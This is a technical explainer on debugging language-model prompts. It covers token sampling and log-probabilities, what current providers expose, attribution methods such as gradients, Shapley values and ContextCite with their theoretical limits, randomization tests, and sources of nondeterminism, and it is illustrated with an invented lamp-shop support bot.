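# Explaining a language model's output in order to debug its prompt, and the limits of the tools

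## What a developer is asking and what can be seen

A large language model is a program that continues text. The prompt is all the text the model receives in one call: instructions, worked examples, retrieved documents and the user's message. The completion is the text the model generates in reply. Developers build support assistants, coding tools and document search this way, usually with fixed instructions and a user message that changes from call to call. When a completion is wrong, the developer wants to know what in the prompt or the model led to it, and what to change.

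Ordinary debugging habits work poorly on prompts. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts with conventional programs. A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, reports an error with a stack trace (the list of function calls in progress at the failure), and can be stepped through line by line. A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, and it may produce a fluent wrong answer where a program would report an error. The engineer can only change the prompt and check the new output, which is why developers in the studies the paper reviews describe the work as slow trial and error.

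### How a completion arises

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word. From these the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the position after it. This goes on until the draw yields a special token that marks the end, or the reply reaches a length limit. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of a completion y. The probability of the whole completion is then a product:

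p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a completion has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.432. The product of several hundred probabilities is inconveniently small, so instead of multiplying them, software adds their logarithms, called log-probabilities. Here the log-probabilities are about −0.51, −0.11 and −0.22, and their sum is about −0.84.

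After the first token, each token's probability depends on the tokens already drawn. A reply that happens to open with "Yes" will tend to justify that answer, even if "No" was almost as likely as the first token. So a completion is sometimes partly the result of a random draw that could have gone the other way.

A few settings affect which token is drawn. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. If "Yes" and "No" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the more probable token is always chosen. Google's developer reference page *Generate content with the Gemini API* defines two filters. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities sum to p, so with candidates at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a top-p of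 0.5, it drops the third. Fixing the seed is meant to repeat the same draws, but Google promises only a best effort and warns that some variation remains even at temperature 0, so one run is weak evidence about a prompt.

Many current models add a step. They first generate reasoning, text in which the model works on the problem, and only then the answer. If r stands for a stretch of reasoning, the probability of the answer given the prompt is a sum over everything the model might have written first:

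p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Nobody can compute that sum exactly, because there are too many possible r. The probability of the answer given one particular r is easy to compute but much less informative. When the reasoning ends in yes, the word "Yes" may have a probability close to 1 even if the answer was very uncertain before the reasoning began.

### Four questions in one

Suppose a lamp shop runs a support bot on these instructions: "You answer customers of a lamp shop. Begin every answer with yes or no. Customers may return unused lamps within 30 days." A customer writes, "I bought an outlet lamp 12 days ago. I assume I can send it back?" The bot says yes, the customer can return it within 30 days, but the shop does not take back outlet lamps. The example and its results are invented, but the developer's question, "why did it say that?", is the usual one, and it can mean at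 least four things.

*Which part of the prompt mattered?* Suppose the developer changes the customer's last sentence to a neutral "Can I send it back?" and the bot mostly answers no. The developer then restores the original message and deletes the sentence giving the shop's returns policy, and the bot still mostly says that the customer can return the item within 30 days. By this test, the customer's "I assume" mattered a good deal and the policy hardly mattered.

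*What computation ran?* The policy sentence may have played a larger role than the deletion suggests. The model may have copied "30" from the sentence when it was present and defaulted to a figure common to many shops when it was gone. Deleting text lets the developer compare the outputs of two runs, but it doesn't show what happened inside either one.

*What in training made the model behave this way?* Perhaps the training text contained thousands of shop pages with a 30-day limit, and perhaps human raters later preferred agreeable replies. The lamp bot's developer can do little about either except train the model further or choose another.

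*What edit would change the result?* The obvious edit is to add "Outlet sales are final." A tool that scores parts of the prompt could not have pointed to that sentence, because it can only score text that is already there. The part that did matter was the customer's phrasing, which the developer can't edit.

Only the question about edits is about finding a fix. Answers to the others can still suggest edits worth trying. For example, a developer who learns that the bot gives way to customers' assumptions might add an instruction against it, which could also help with complaints that have nothing to do with lamps from the outlet. But a successful edit is poor evidence for any one theory of the cause, because the added instruction might fix the reply whether the trouble lay in the customer's wording, in a habit from training or in both.

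### The tools, and two ways to judge an explanation

A developer can look for answers with four kinds of tool. Input attribution scores each part of the prompt by its influence on the completion. The simplest method is to remove the part and measure what changes. A self-explanation is the model's own account of its answer, either the reasoning it writes beforehand or the reasons it gives when asked afterwards. Internal measurements read, and sometimes alter, the numbers the model computes between prompt and output. An execution trace records the model calls, document retrievals and tool calls behind an application's output. It would show, for instance, whether the bot had retrieved the shop's page on outlet sales.

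None of these directly connects the output to the model's training. They also can't confirm that a fix works, so the developer has to edit the prompt and run it again.

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reports what produced the output, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to a reader. If the developer asks the lamp bot for its reasons, it may answer that the policy allows returns within 30 days and that 12 is less than 30. This explanation is highly plausible, since the arithmetic is right and the policy is real. But it is unfaithful because it leaves out the customer's "I assume", on which the yes depended. A developer who believed it would rewrite the policy sentence, and the bot would give the same wrong answer to the next customer who stated an assumption.

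An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. A table of scores that puts most of the weight on the word "assume" could be faithful, yet a developer might dismiss it as noise because it looks nothing like a reason. A developer can judge plausibility by reading an explanation carefully, but has to test faithfulness against the model's behavior or internal state. An explanation can also be faithful about one thing and not another. The deletion results above correctly show what the answer depended on, but they would mislead anyone who took them for a description of the computation.

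### What each level of access allows

How much of this a developer can test depends on what the model's provider makes available. There are roughly three levels of access: the completion's text alone, the text with log-probabilities, and the model's full weights (its parameters).

| Tool | Text only | Text and log-probabilities | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for parts of the prompt | Only by editing, rerunning and comparing replies | Also from shifts in token probabilities | Also from gradients, and for any chosen completion |
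| The model's own account | Reasons on request, and any reasoning the provider returns | The same | The raw reasoning as well |
| Measurements inside the model | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Execution traces | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Log-probabilities can show changes that are hard to see in the replies themselves. If deleting the returns policy from a prompt lowers the probability of an opening "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.52, most replies will look the same as before. With log-probabilities, a developer can detect the shift by calling each version of the prompt once, at least when no hidden reasoning comes before the reply. Detecting it by counting replies would take hundreds of calls to each version.

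Commercial interfaces, however, supply log-probabilities only for the tokens the model has just generated and a limited number of alternatives at each position (at most 20 in Google's interface). To compare two prompts properly, the developer needs the probability of the *original* completion under the *edited* prompt, which is the product formula with a new x and the old y. If the model's new reply departs from the old one at the second word, the interface doesn't supply the figures for the rest of the old reply. One workaround is prefilling, in which the developer supplies the beginning of the reply and the model continues from it. The developer can then work through the old completion token by token, but this is slow, and the provider has to allow prefilling.

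These obstacles disappear with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can compute the probability of any text after any prompt. They can also compute gradients, which measure how fast an output probability changes as each input changes slightly, and inspect activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. The training question stays mostly open, because the developer cannot tell from the weights alone which training texts shaped them. Many applications also use a commercial model instead, and a finding about one model may not hold for another.

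### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return in late 2026

Developers have largely lost the middle level of access to the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers moving applications to that family of models, says that a request must leave out log-probabilities, temperature and top-p unless its reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so log-probabilities are unavailable for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but a developer who uses it is examining the model without its reasoning, and that version may fail in different places from the one customers use.

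Support was inconsistent even before that. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 worked with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Google has moved in the same direction. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced log-probabilities as a way to see why Gemini had picked one word over another. In a question on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the two newer models did not. According to a one-line reply, this is the intended behavior for all 3.X models. The reply does not cover Gemini 4, and the reference page still defines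 the log-probability fields without listing the models that support them, so a developer has to test the model to find out. In September 2026, Google also restricted the 2.5 models to developers who had used them before, so others cannot fall back on them.

Developers are also losing control over sampling. Google's migration guide requires them to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from requests to Gemini 4, along with prefilled model turns. They can therefore no longer set the temperature to 0, which used to make repeated runs nearly identical, or prefill an old completion to step through it token by token. Google recommends that developers who want determinism write explicit rules into the instructions instead.

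The sample responses in *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to reasoning in the Claude models, contain reasoning blocks, text and tool calls, but no log-probabilities.

All three companies also withhold the raw reasoning and offer a summary of it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, developers get the summary only on request. The same is true in Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the 2.5 and 3 series and advises developers to study the summary when a response is not what they expected. Anthropic is the most explicit about how its summaries are made. A different model writes them, and no setting returns the original reasoning. Its newer models also return the summary only on request, and on several of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, a prompt that tries to get the reasoning included in the reply may be refused. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models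 give more detail at the start of the reasoning, which Anthropic calls particularly helpful for prompt engineering.

In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, developers objected when Google replaced models' raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its workbench for trying out prompts. Google conceded that the raw reasoning was useful for debugging, and acknowledged that access to it could become a critical requirement as models do more of their work while reasoning.

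When a summary of a model's reasoning leaves something out, a developer can't tell from the summary alone whether the reasoning left it out too. Suppose the summary for the lamp bot doesn't mention the customer's "I assume". The reasoning may never have mentioned the phrase even though it affected the answer, which would make the reasoning unfaithful. Or the reasoning may have discussed it at length and the summarizing model dropped it. A developer with the raw text could quickly tell which had happened.

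A developer using a closed model can still ask it to explain its output. OpenAI recommends this for applications that load many instruction files. The prompt should tell GPT-6 Astra that if a file causes it to stop early or depart from the user's request, it should name the file, quote the line, and separate what the file requires from its own interpretation. The developer can then confirm that the line exists, but has to delete it and run the task again to find out whether it caused the stop.

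## Formal analysis of scores for parts of a prompt

A developer can score a line of a prompt by deleting it and running the prompt again. Other methods compute gradients, average over many deletions, or fit a small statistical model to the results. All these methods give each part of the prompt a score, but they measure different things, so two correct sets of scores can rank the same parts quite differently.

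Every method explains a number, f, which is usually the log-probability of the completion that the model produced, or of one token in it. To explain a phrase, such as the lamp bot's "within 30 days", a developer sets f to the log-probability of those words given the prompt and the reply up to that point.

### Scores from gradients

Before a model does anything else with a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Write eᵢ for the embedding of token i. A developer with the model's weights can compute the gradient ∂f/∂eᵢ, which has one entry for each number in eᵢ. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of those entries:

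Gᵢ = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖₁

As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) explains, the model behaves roughly like a linear function close to the actual prompt, and the gradient gives its slopes. If the gradient for a token has a large norm, a small change to that token's embedding would change f a lot. The norm has no sign, so a token that pushed toward the completion can score the same as one that pushed against it.

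Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

GIᵢ = (∂f/∂eᵢ) · eᵢ

This estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, using only the slope at the full prompt.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, changed what such scores explain by comparing the token the model produced with a foil, a token it might have produced instead. Suppose the lamp bot opens with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. Without the instruction to begin with yes or no, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, because many replies open with some other word. Without the customer's "I assume", they are 0.3 and 0.7. Either deletion lowers the probability of "Yes" by 0.3, so an ordinary deletion score ranks the two parts equally. The contrastive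 score subtracts the drop in "No" from the drop in "Yes". The instruction gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and "I assume" gets 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6. These scores are a much better guide to why the bot said yes rather than no.

A slope at one point can mislead when several parts of a prompt push the same way. If five sentences together have brought "Yes" to a probability of 0.999, a small change to any of them makes almost no difference, and all five may get gradients near zero. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual prompt. The baseline stands for an absence of information, and for text it can be a zero embedding at every position. With e for the actual embeddings and e′ for the baseline, the score of token i is

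Aᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the prompt. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at, say, 50 or 200 values of α and averaging. When f is smooth enough along the path, the scores obey the completeness identity:

Σᵢ Aᵢ = f(e) − f(e′)

Integrated Gradients scores divide the whole difference in the model's output between prompt and baseline among the tokens. The division depends on the choice of baseline, and the points along the path between baseline and prompt don't correspond to any text that anyone could send to the model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the uniqueness claims in the 2017 paper that introduced the method, and gives other sets of requirements that only Integrated Gradients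 satisfies.

### Scores from deletions

A developer can do without gradients by deleting text. Divide the prompt into d parts, such as sentences, and let v(S) be the score of the original completion when the prompt keeps only the parts in the set S. With a closed model that returns no log-probabilities, v(S) can be the share of sampled replies that show the behavior in question. Leave-one-out deletes part i from the full set N and records the drop:

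LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Leave-one-out scoring takes one run for each part and one for the full prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes several ways to reduce the computation. One is to compute the scores on a smaller stand-in model, but the smaller the stand-in, the less closely its scores match those of the developer's model.

Leave-one-out tests each part only in the company of all the others. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every company a part could keep. Imagine adding the parts to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and noting how much v rises when part i goes in. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

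φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this and several other methods into one framework, SHAP. It showed that among scores that add up part by part, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The scores plus a starting value must sum to the model's output. A part that is missing from the input must get zero. A part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

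An exact calculation needs v for every subset, which means 1,024 versions of a 10-part prompt and more than a million of a 20-part prompt. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of subsets, and Lundberg and Lee showed that a suitably weighted linear regression can produce these estimates.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also use regression, but with a simpler aim. Their method splits the context into sentences and deletes random subsets of them, each sentence having an even chance of staying. After each deletion it records the probability p of the original response and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear formula can run past 0 and 1 and a probability can't. Then it fits

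log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it went. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes weights for their size and sets many of them to exactly zero, which suits responses that depend on a handful of sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs.

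Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that cause a statement from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence doesn't support the false statement, but it should still get a high score because it caused the statement. This makes their method interesting for debugging and distinguishes it from asking a model to cite its sources.

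### Two instructions, A and B

The differences between the methods are easiest to see when a prompt has just two instructions, A and B, and the developer wants to eliminate a behavior. Let v be 1 if the behavior appears and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the lamp bot never mentions that customers pay return postage. Instruction A tells it to answer in one sentence, and instruction B tells it to leave out charges unless the customer asks. Either instruction is enough to keep postage out of the reply. Deleting just one changes nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out scores both instructions 0.

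Or suppose the bot accepts returns of outlet lamps. Part A of the prompt is an instruction to treat anyone with an order number as a member, and part B is a rule that members may return any item. The bot accepts these returns only with both parts present, so deleting either one stops the behavior, and leave-one-out gives each part a score of 1.

With only two parts, the Shapley formula shrinks to an average of two numbers, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes it out:

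φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

For the postage problem this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. For the outlet problem it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. Instruction B gets the same score as A in each case.

| | Either alone triggers the behavior | The behavior takes both |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(A), v(B) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| v(AB) | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
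| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Interaction: v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) | −1 | 1 |

A developer who sees 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell whether deleting one instruction will fix the bot or do nothing. More samples wouldn't help, because the values are already exact and the formula has averaged away the difference between the two cases. Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of deleting either instruction alone, but not of deleting both. A developer who took the two zeros to mean that neither instruction mattered, and deleted both, would change the bot's behavior completely.

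A least-squares linear fit to the four values of v gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases. Integrated Gradients gives the same weights if v is extended to a smooth function of two numbers a and b that run from 0 to 1, using a + b − ab when either instruction is enough and ab when both are needed. The plain gradient at the full prompt matches leave-one-out, giving 0 and 0 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second. Methods that use only the neighborhood of the full prompt can show what a single deletion from it would do. Averaging over a range of prompts loses that information but reveals an instruction whose effect another instruction is covering.

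The interaction term in the last row of the table separates the two cases. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, estimated such terms on a real but tiny task. They gave two open-weight models the sum "3+2=", preceded by every combination of an optional instruction and ten worked examples, five of them wrong. That made 8,192 prompts, and they regressed the probability of "5" on which parts each prompt contained. In a fit without interactions, the weights correlated with Shapley values at 0.97 for one model and 0.997 for the other, so a developer would have learned much the same from either. In the fit with interactions, the terms kept for pairs of wrong examples were usually positive (11 of 14 for Mistral-7B, 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS-20B), so a second wrong example tended to do less further damage.

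Redundancy is a bigger problem in applications that retrieve documents, because several passages may contain the same fact and the model may already know it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can show where a model's claims come from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. ContextCite, run on one of them, scored 0.507. When a passage is deleted, the model can still produce the same figure from another passage or from memory, as the lamp bot did with its 30 days. Deletion can also overstate a part's role. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that removing the user's question disrupts the reply regardless of what evidence the prompt contains, so the question can get most of the credit for an answer that a document supplied.

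Searching a long prompt for interactions takes many model runs. *SPEX* (2025) handles inputs of about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few interactions matter, but even for 100 parts it needs roughly 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of them, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). *ProxySPEX* needs about a tenth as many runs because it uses the fact that when a large group of parts interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. With ten instructions, a developer can test the full prompt, every single deletion and every deletion of a pair in 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 versions. These are enough to reveal any two instructions that each make up for the other's removal, but not groups of three that do the same.

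Shapley values are better suited to dividing up a total. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends their use in finance, where a language model's output may be a measure of risk and a risk manager wants to know how much each input contributed to it. Leave-one-out would be a poor choice here, because its scores for A and B sum to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, when the total is 1.

### The Attribution Contract

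The A/B example has a single output to explain. But a language model's earlier words are also part of its input, so a method that scores the whole input will score them along with the prompt. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that such scores have no fixed meaning until whoever computes them has settled five things, with the initials SCOPE:

- Score: the number under study, such as the probability or log-probability of a token.
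- Conditioning: what stays fixed during the calculation.
- Output: the token, phrase or whole reply to explain.
- Process: how the model generates text, for example from left to right.
- Eligible features: the parts of the input that may receive a score.

Nguyen's main illustration is a summary that contains an invented fact. The developer picks the false token and computes scores for the source document and the summary so far. The few summary words just before the false token get most of the total score, and the document gets little. The developer concludes that the document played no part and starts adjusting how the application samples tokens. But these scores only show which words helped to predict the next one, and the words just before it are often good predictors. To find out what in the document led to the invention, the developer has to hold the earlier summary words fixed and score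 only the document. This might reveal an ambiguous sentence in the document, which would need a different fix.

Nguyen measured how much attribution a model's own words receive by running Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open-weight model, as it answered 120 questions in at most 16 tokens each. When every input token was eligible, the model's earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the markers that structure a chat, much of it to the opening marker, which carries no content.

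Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a map as a measure of the prompt's influence. The answer's wording was itself a result of the question, so the 29% doesn't show that the question mattered less than that wording. In the lamp bot's reply, "Yes, you can" helps to predict "return it within 30 days", but the customer's "I assume" helped to produce the "Yes". When Nguyen held the earlier answer tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed, and nearly half of the top five were different.

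Holding the earlier words fixed also leaves out of the scores any influence the prompt had through those words. If the developer explains only "within 30 days" and keeps "Yes, you can" in place, the table doesn't show the effect of "I assume" on the "Yes". Taking the whole reply as the output includes that effect. The problem is larger with reasoning models, since the fixed text may include pages of reasoning through which most of the prompt's influence passed.

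A token's probability and its log-probability always rise and fall together, but using one or the other as the score produced rankings of the prompt tokens that correlated at only 0.47. If tables from two tools disagree, a developer should first check whether the tools use the same score.

Nguyen also found that completeness can fail for Integrated Gradients in practice. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. As the input moves along the path from baseline to prompt, the router switches experts, which makes f jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so the scores no longer add up to the total change in f. On 60 questions, the median gap was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Adding steps usually reduces numerical error, but here it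 didn't reliably help. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices to those it made for the real prompt, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

On 91% of the tokens Nguyen examined, deleting input in order of its score had a greater effect than deleting it in random order, and the size of the gap had little to do with how well a ranking performed. All these results come from short answers and one attribution method, so the percentages may differ for longer answers or other methods. But the point about eligible features applies to any model that takes its own output as input.

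### The impossibility theorems

Completeness is no guarantee of usefulness even where it holds. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with two common properties can do no better than guessing at how a model will respond when one input feature changes. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the output at the input x and the average output over a set of baseline inputs μ:

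Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, it gives each feature the same score it would give that feature for its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorems hold under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. Second, for any behavior inside the neighborhood, the family of possible models must include models that match that behavior there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

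Under these conditions, for any behavior near x and any score, some model has both. For example, suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. Completeness then requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). If the model is the straight line f(x) = x, the score is 1. The score is also 1 if the model rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Raising the feature slightly from its current value raises the first model's output but lowers the second's.

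The main theorem turns this into a limit on any decision that a user makes from the scores alone. Suppose the user wants to know whether a model has one behavior or another, say whether its output depends on a feature at all. Sensitivity is the chance of reporting a dependence where there is one, specificity is the chance of reporting none where there is none, and both refer to the worst case over the models in question. Then

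specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives exactly 1 − sensitivity, so the scores have added nothing.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the worst case might be rare in practice. They trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

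None of these were language models, and applying the theorems to prompts takes some care. The theorems concern features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, while an instruction is often just present or absent. Even for such instructions, identical Shapley values can go with opposite results of a deletion, as in the A/B example. Nguyen adds that Integrated Gradients isn't complete on a mixture-of-experts model, so the theorems don't apply to it there, but this doesn't show that the method is reliable.

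The theorems leave several options open. Plain gradients provably detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change, but a developer can't change a word by a tiny amount. Leave-one-out isn't complete, so the theorems don't cover it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and proves a positive result for scores for groups of features. In the A/B example, deleting the two instructions together gives the pair a score of 1 in both cases, which shows that the cause is somewhere in the pair.

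The most dependable option is to ask a specific question and run the model until the answer is clear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit L on how fast the output can change. To detect a change of size ε as one feature moves over a range δ, a user who tries n random values will never raise a false alarm, and will catch a real dependence with probability at least

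1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The paper's example, with ten features and demanding settings, takes about 20,000 runs. A developer who wants to know whether deleting one instruction will help needs only two versions of the prompt, each run enough times to tell the deletion's effect from random variation between replies.

### Dead salmons

A method may also return a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis but deliberately tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. As a result, some points seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Hartman's notebook *Dead Salmons of Interpretability* repeats the mistake with pure noise, and about 5% of the points pass the usual threshold for significance.

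*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem. Its test is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper cites findings that maps of influential pixels still looked plausible after researchers scrambled an image model's weights, and similar failures for methods that examine a network's internal state. So a sensible-looking table of scores is weak evidence that the scores reflect anything the model has learned.

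The remedy they propose is a statistical test. Choose a number T that measures how good an explanation is. For attribution scores, T could be the correlation between the scores and the real effects of changing the input. Compute it for the trained model, then repeat the whole procedure on B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1)

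With 20 random copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can be fairly cheap.

Méloux and colleagues applied it to probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. Much of that information was already in the words' embeddings and was still there after random layers had processed them.

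The test catches explanations that don't depend on training, but an explanation can pass it and still be one of several that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues describe a network in which either of two internal pathways is enough to produce the output, like the two instructions that keep postage out of the lamp bot's replies. "It runs through A", "it runs through B" and "it runs through both" all predict the output perfectly, and preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help decide between A and B. A further experiment, forcing one pathway on while the input is off, settles the question. The equivalent for a prompt is to run it with A alone, B alone and neither.

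A developer who uses a closed model can't randomize its weights but can still use the formula. The developer inserts 20 irrelevant sentences of similar length into the prompt, one at a time, and measures how much deleting each one changes the reply. If deleting the suspect instruction has a larger effect than deleting any of the 20, then p is about 0.048, and the effect is probably more than the disturbance that any deletion causes.

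## Experiments that change the prompt and measure the output

A developer can test a suspected cause of a failure using only the model. They copy the prompt, remove or reword the suspect part, run both versions many times, and compare how often each fails.

Suppose the lamp bot's prompt has grown to include a worked example in English, and the bot now sometimes answers French customers in English. The developer suspects the example, and can test this by running the prompt with and without it. Before starting, they should write down what counts as a failure, including whether a French reply with an English greeting does, because they may otherwise settle such cases in favor of the new version. They should alternate between the two versions, so that any change on the provider's side affects both. They should also keep the results. A study of real projects, cited by Chen and colleagues, found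 that developers had documented only 21.9% of their prompt changes.

Deleting part of a prompt can remove more than the developer meant to test. The English example may also have kept the bot's replies short, and the length of a reply may affect how likely it is to slip into English. Translating the example into French, with everything else unchanged, is a better test of the language. Rewording is also the only way to test whether the customer's question is causing the problem, since deleting the question leaves the bot with nothing to answer.

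### Why identical calls give different replies

Most of the variation between runs comes from random token sampling, but identical calls can differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how providers run their models.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000 and 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models have the same problem because they add up an enormous number of terms, though with many more digits.

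Rounding alone would give the same error every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the developer can't choose the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the variation comes mainly from changing server load, and that it also affects servers without graphics chips.

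The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how they can change which token the model picks when the top two are nearly tied. Everything after that token may then change too. *The Unseen Variable*, a blog's account of the lab's work, reports that 1,000 identical calls to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. When the lab made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program with this feature, which causes an average slowdown of 34%. The program also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs at higher temperatures repeatable. Only developers who run their own models can use this program.

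Log-probabilities vary for the same reason. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chip types and batch sizes, and found enough variation to affect the text at temperatures above 0. Probabilities near 0 or 1 varied less, and short answers were affected less because they contain fewer tokens. Developers comparing log-probabilities from two prompts should therefore run each prompt a few times before trusting a small difference.

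If the provider allows a choice, the test should use the settings that customers get, even if the output is then less repeatable. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of an opening "Yes" from 0.51 to 0.49. At temperature 0, the edit changes nearly every reply, and the developer may think they have found the cause. At temperature 1, they would see almost no change and would be right to keep looking.

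Current models can look very consistent on some measures. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked each model the same 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times. GPT-5's repeated answers averaged 0.932 for similarity of meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 0.968. But the scores come from embeddings of whole answers, and two long answers can be very similar overall and still disagree on the one fact that matters, so counting failures is a better way to debug a prompt.

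### How many runs to make

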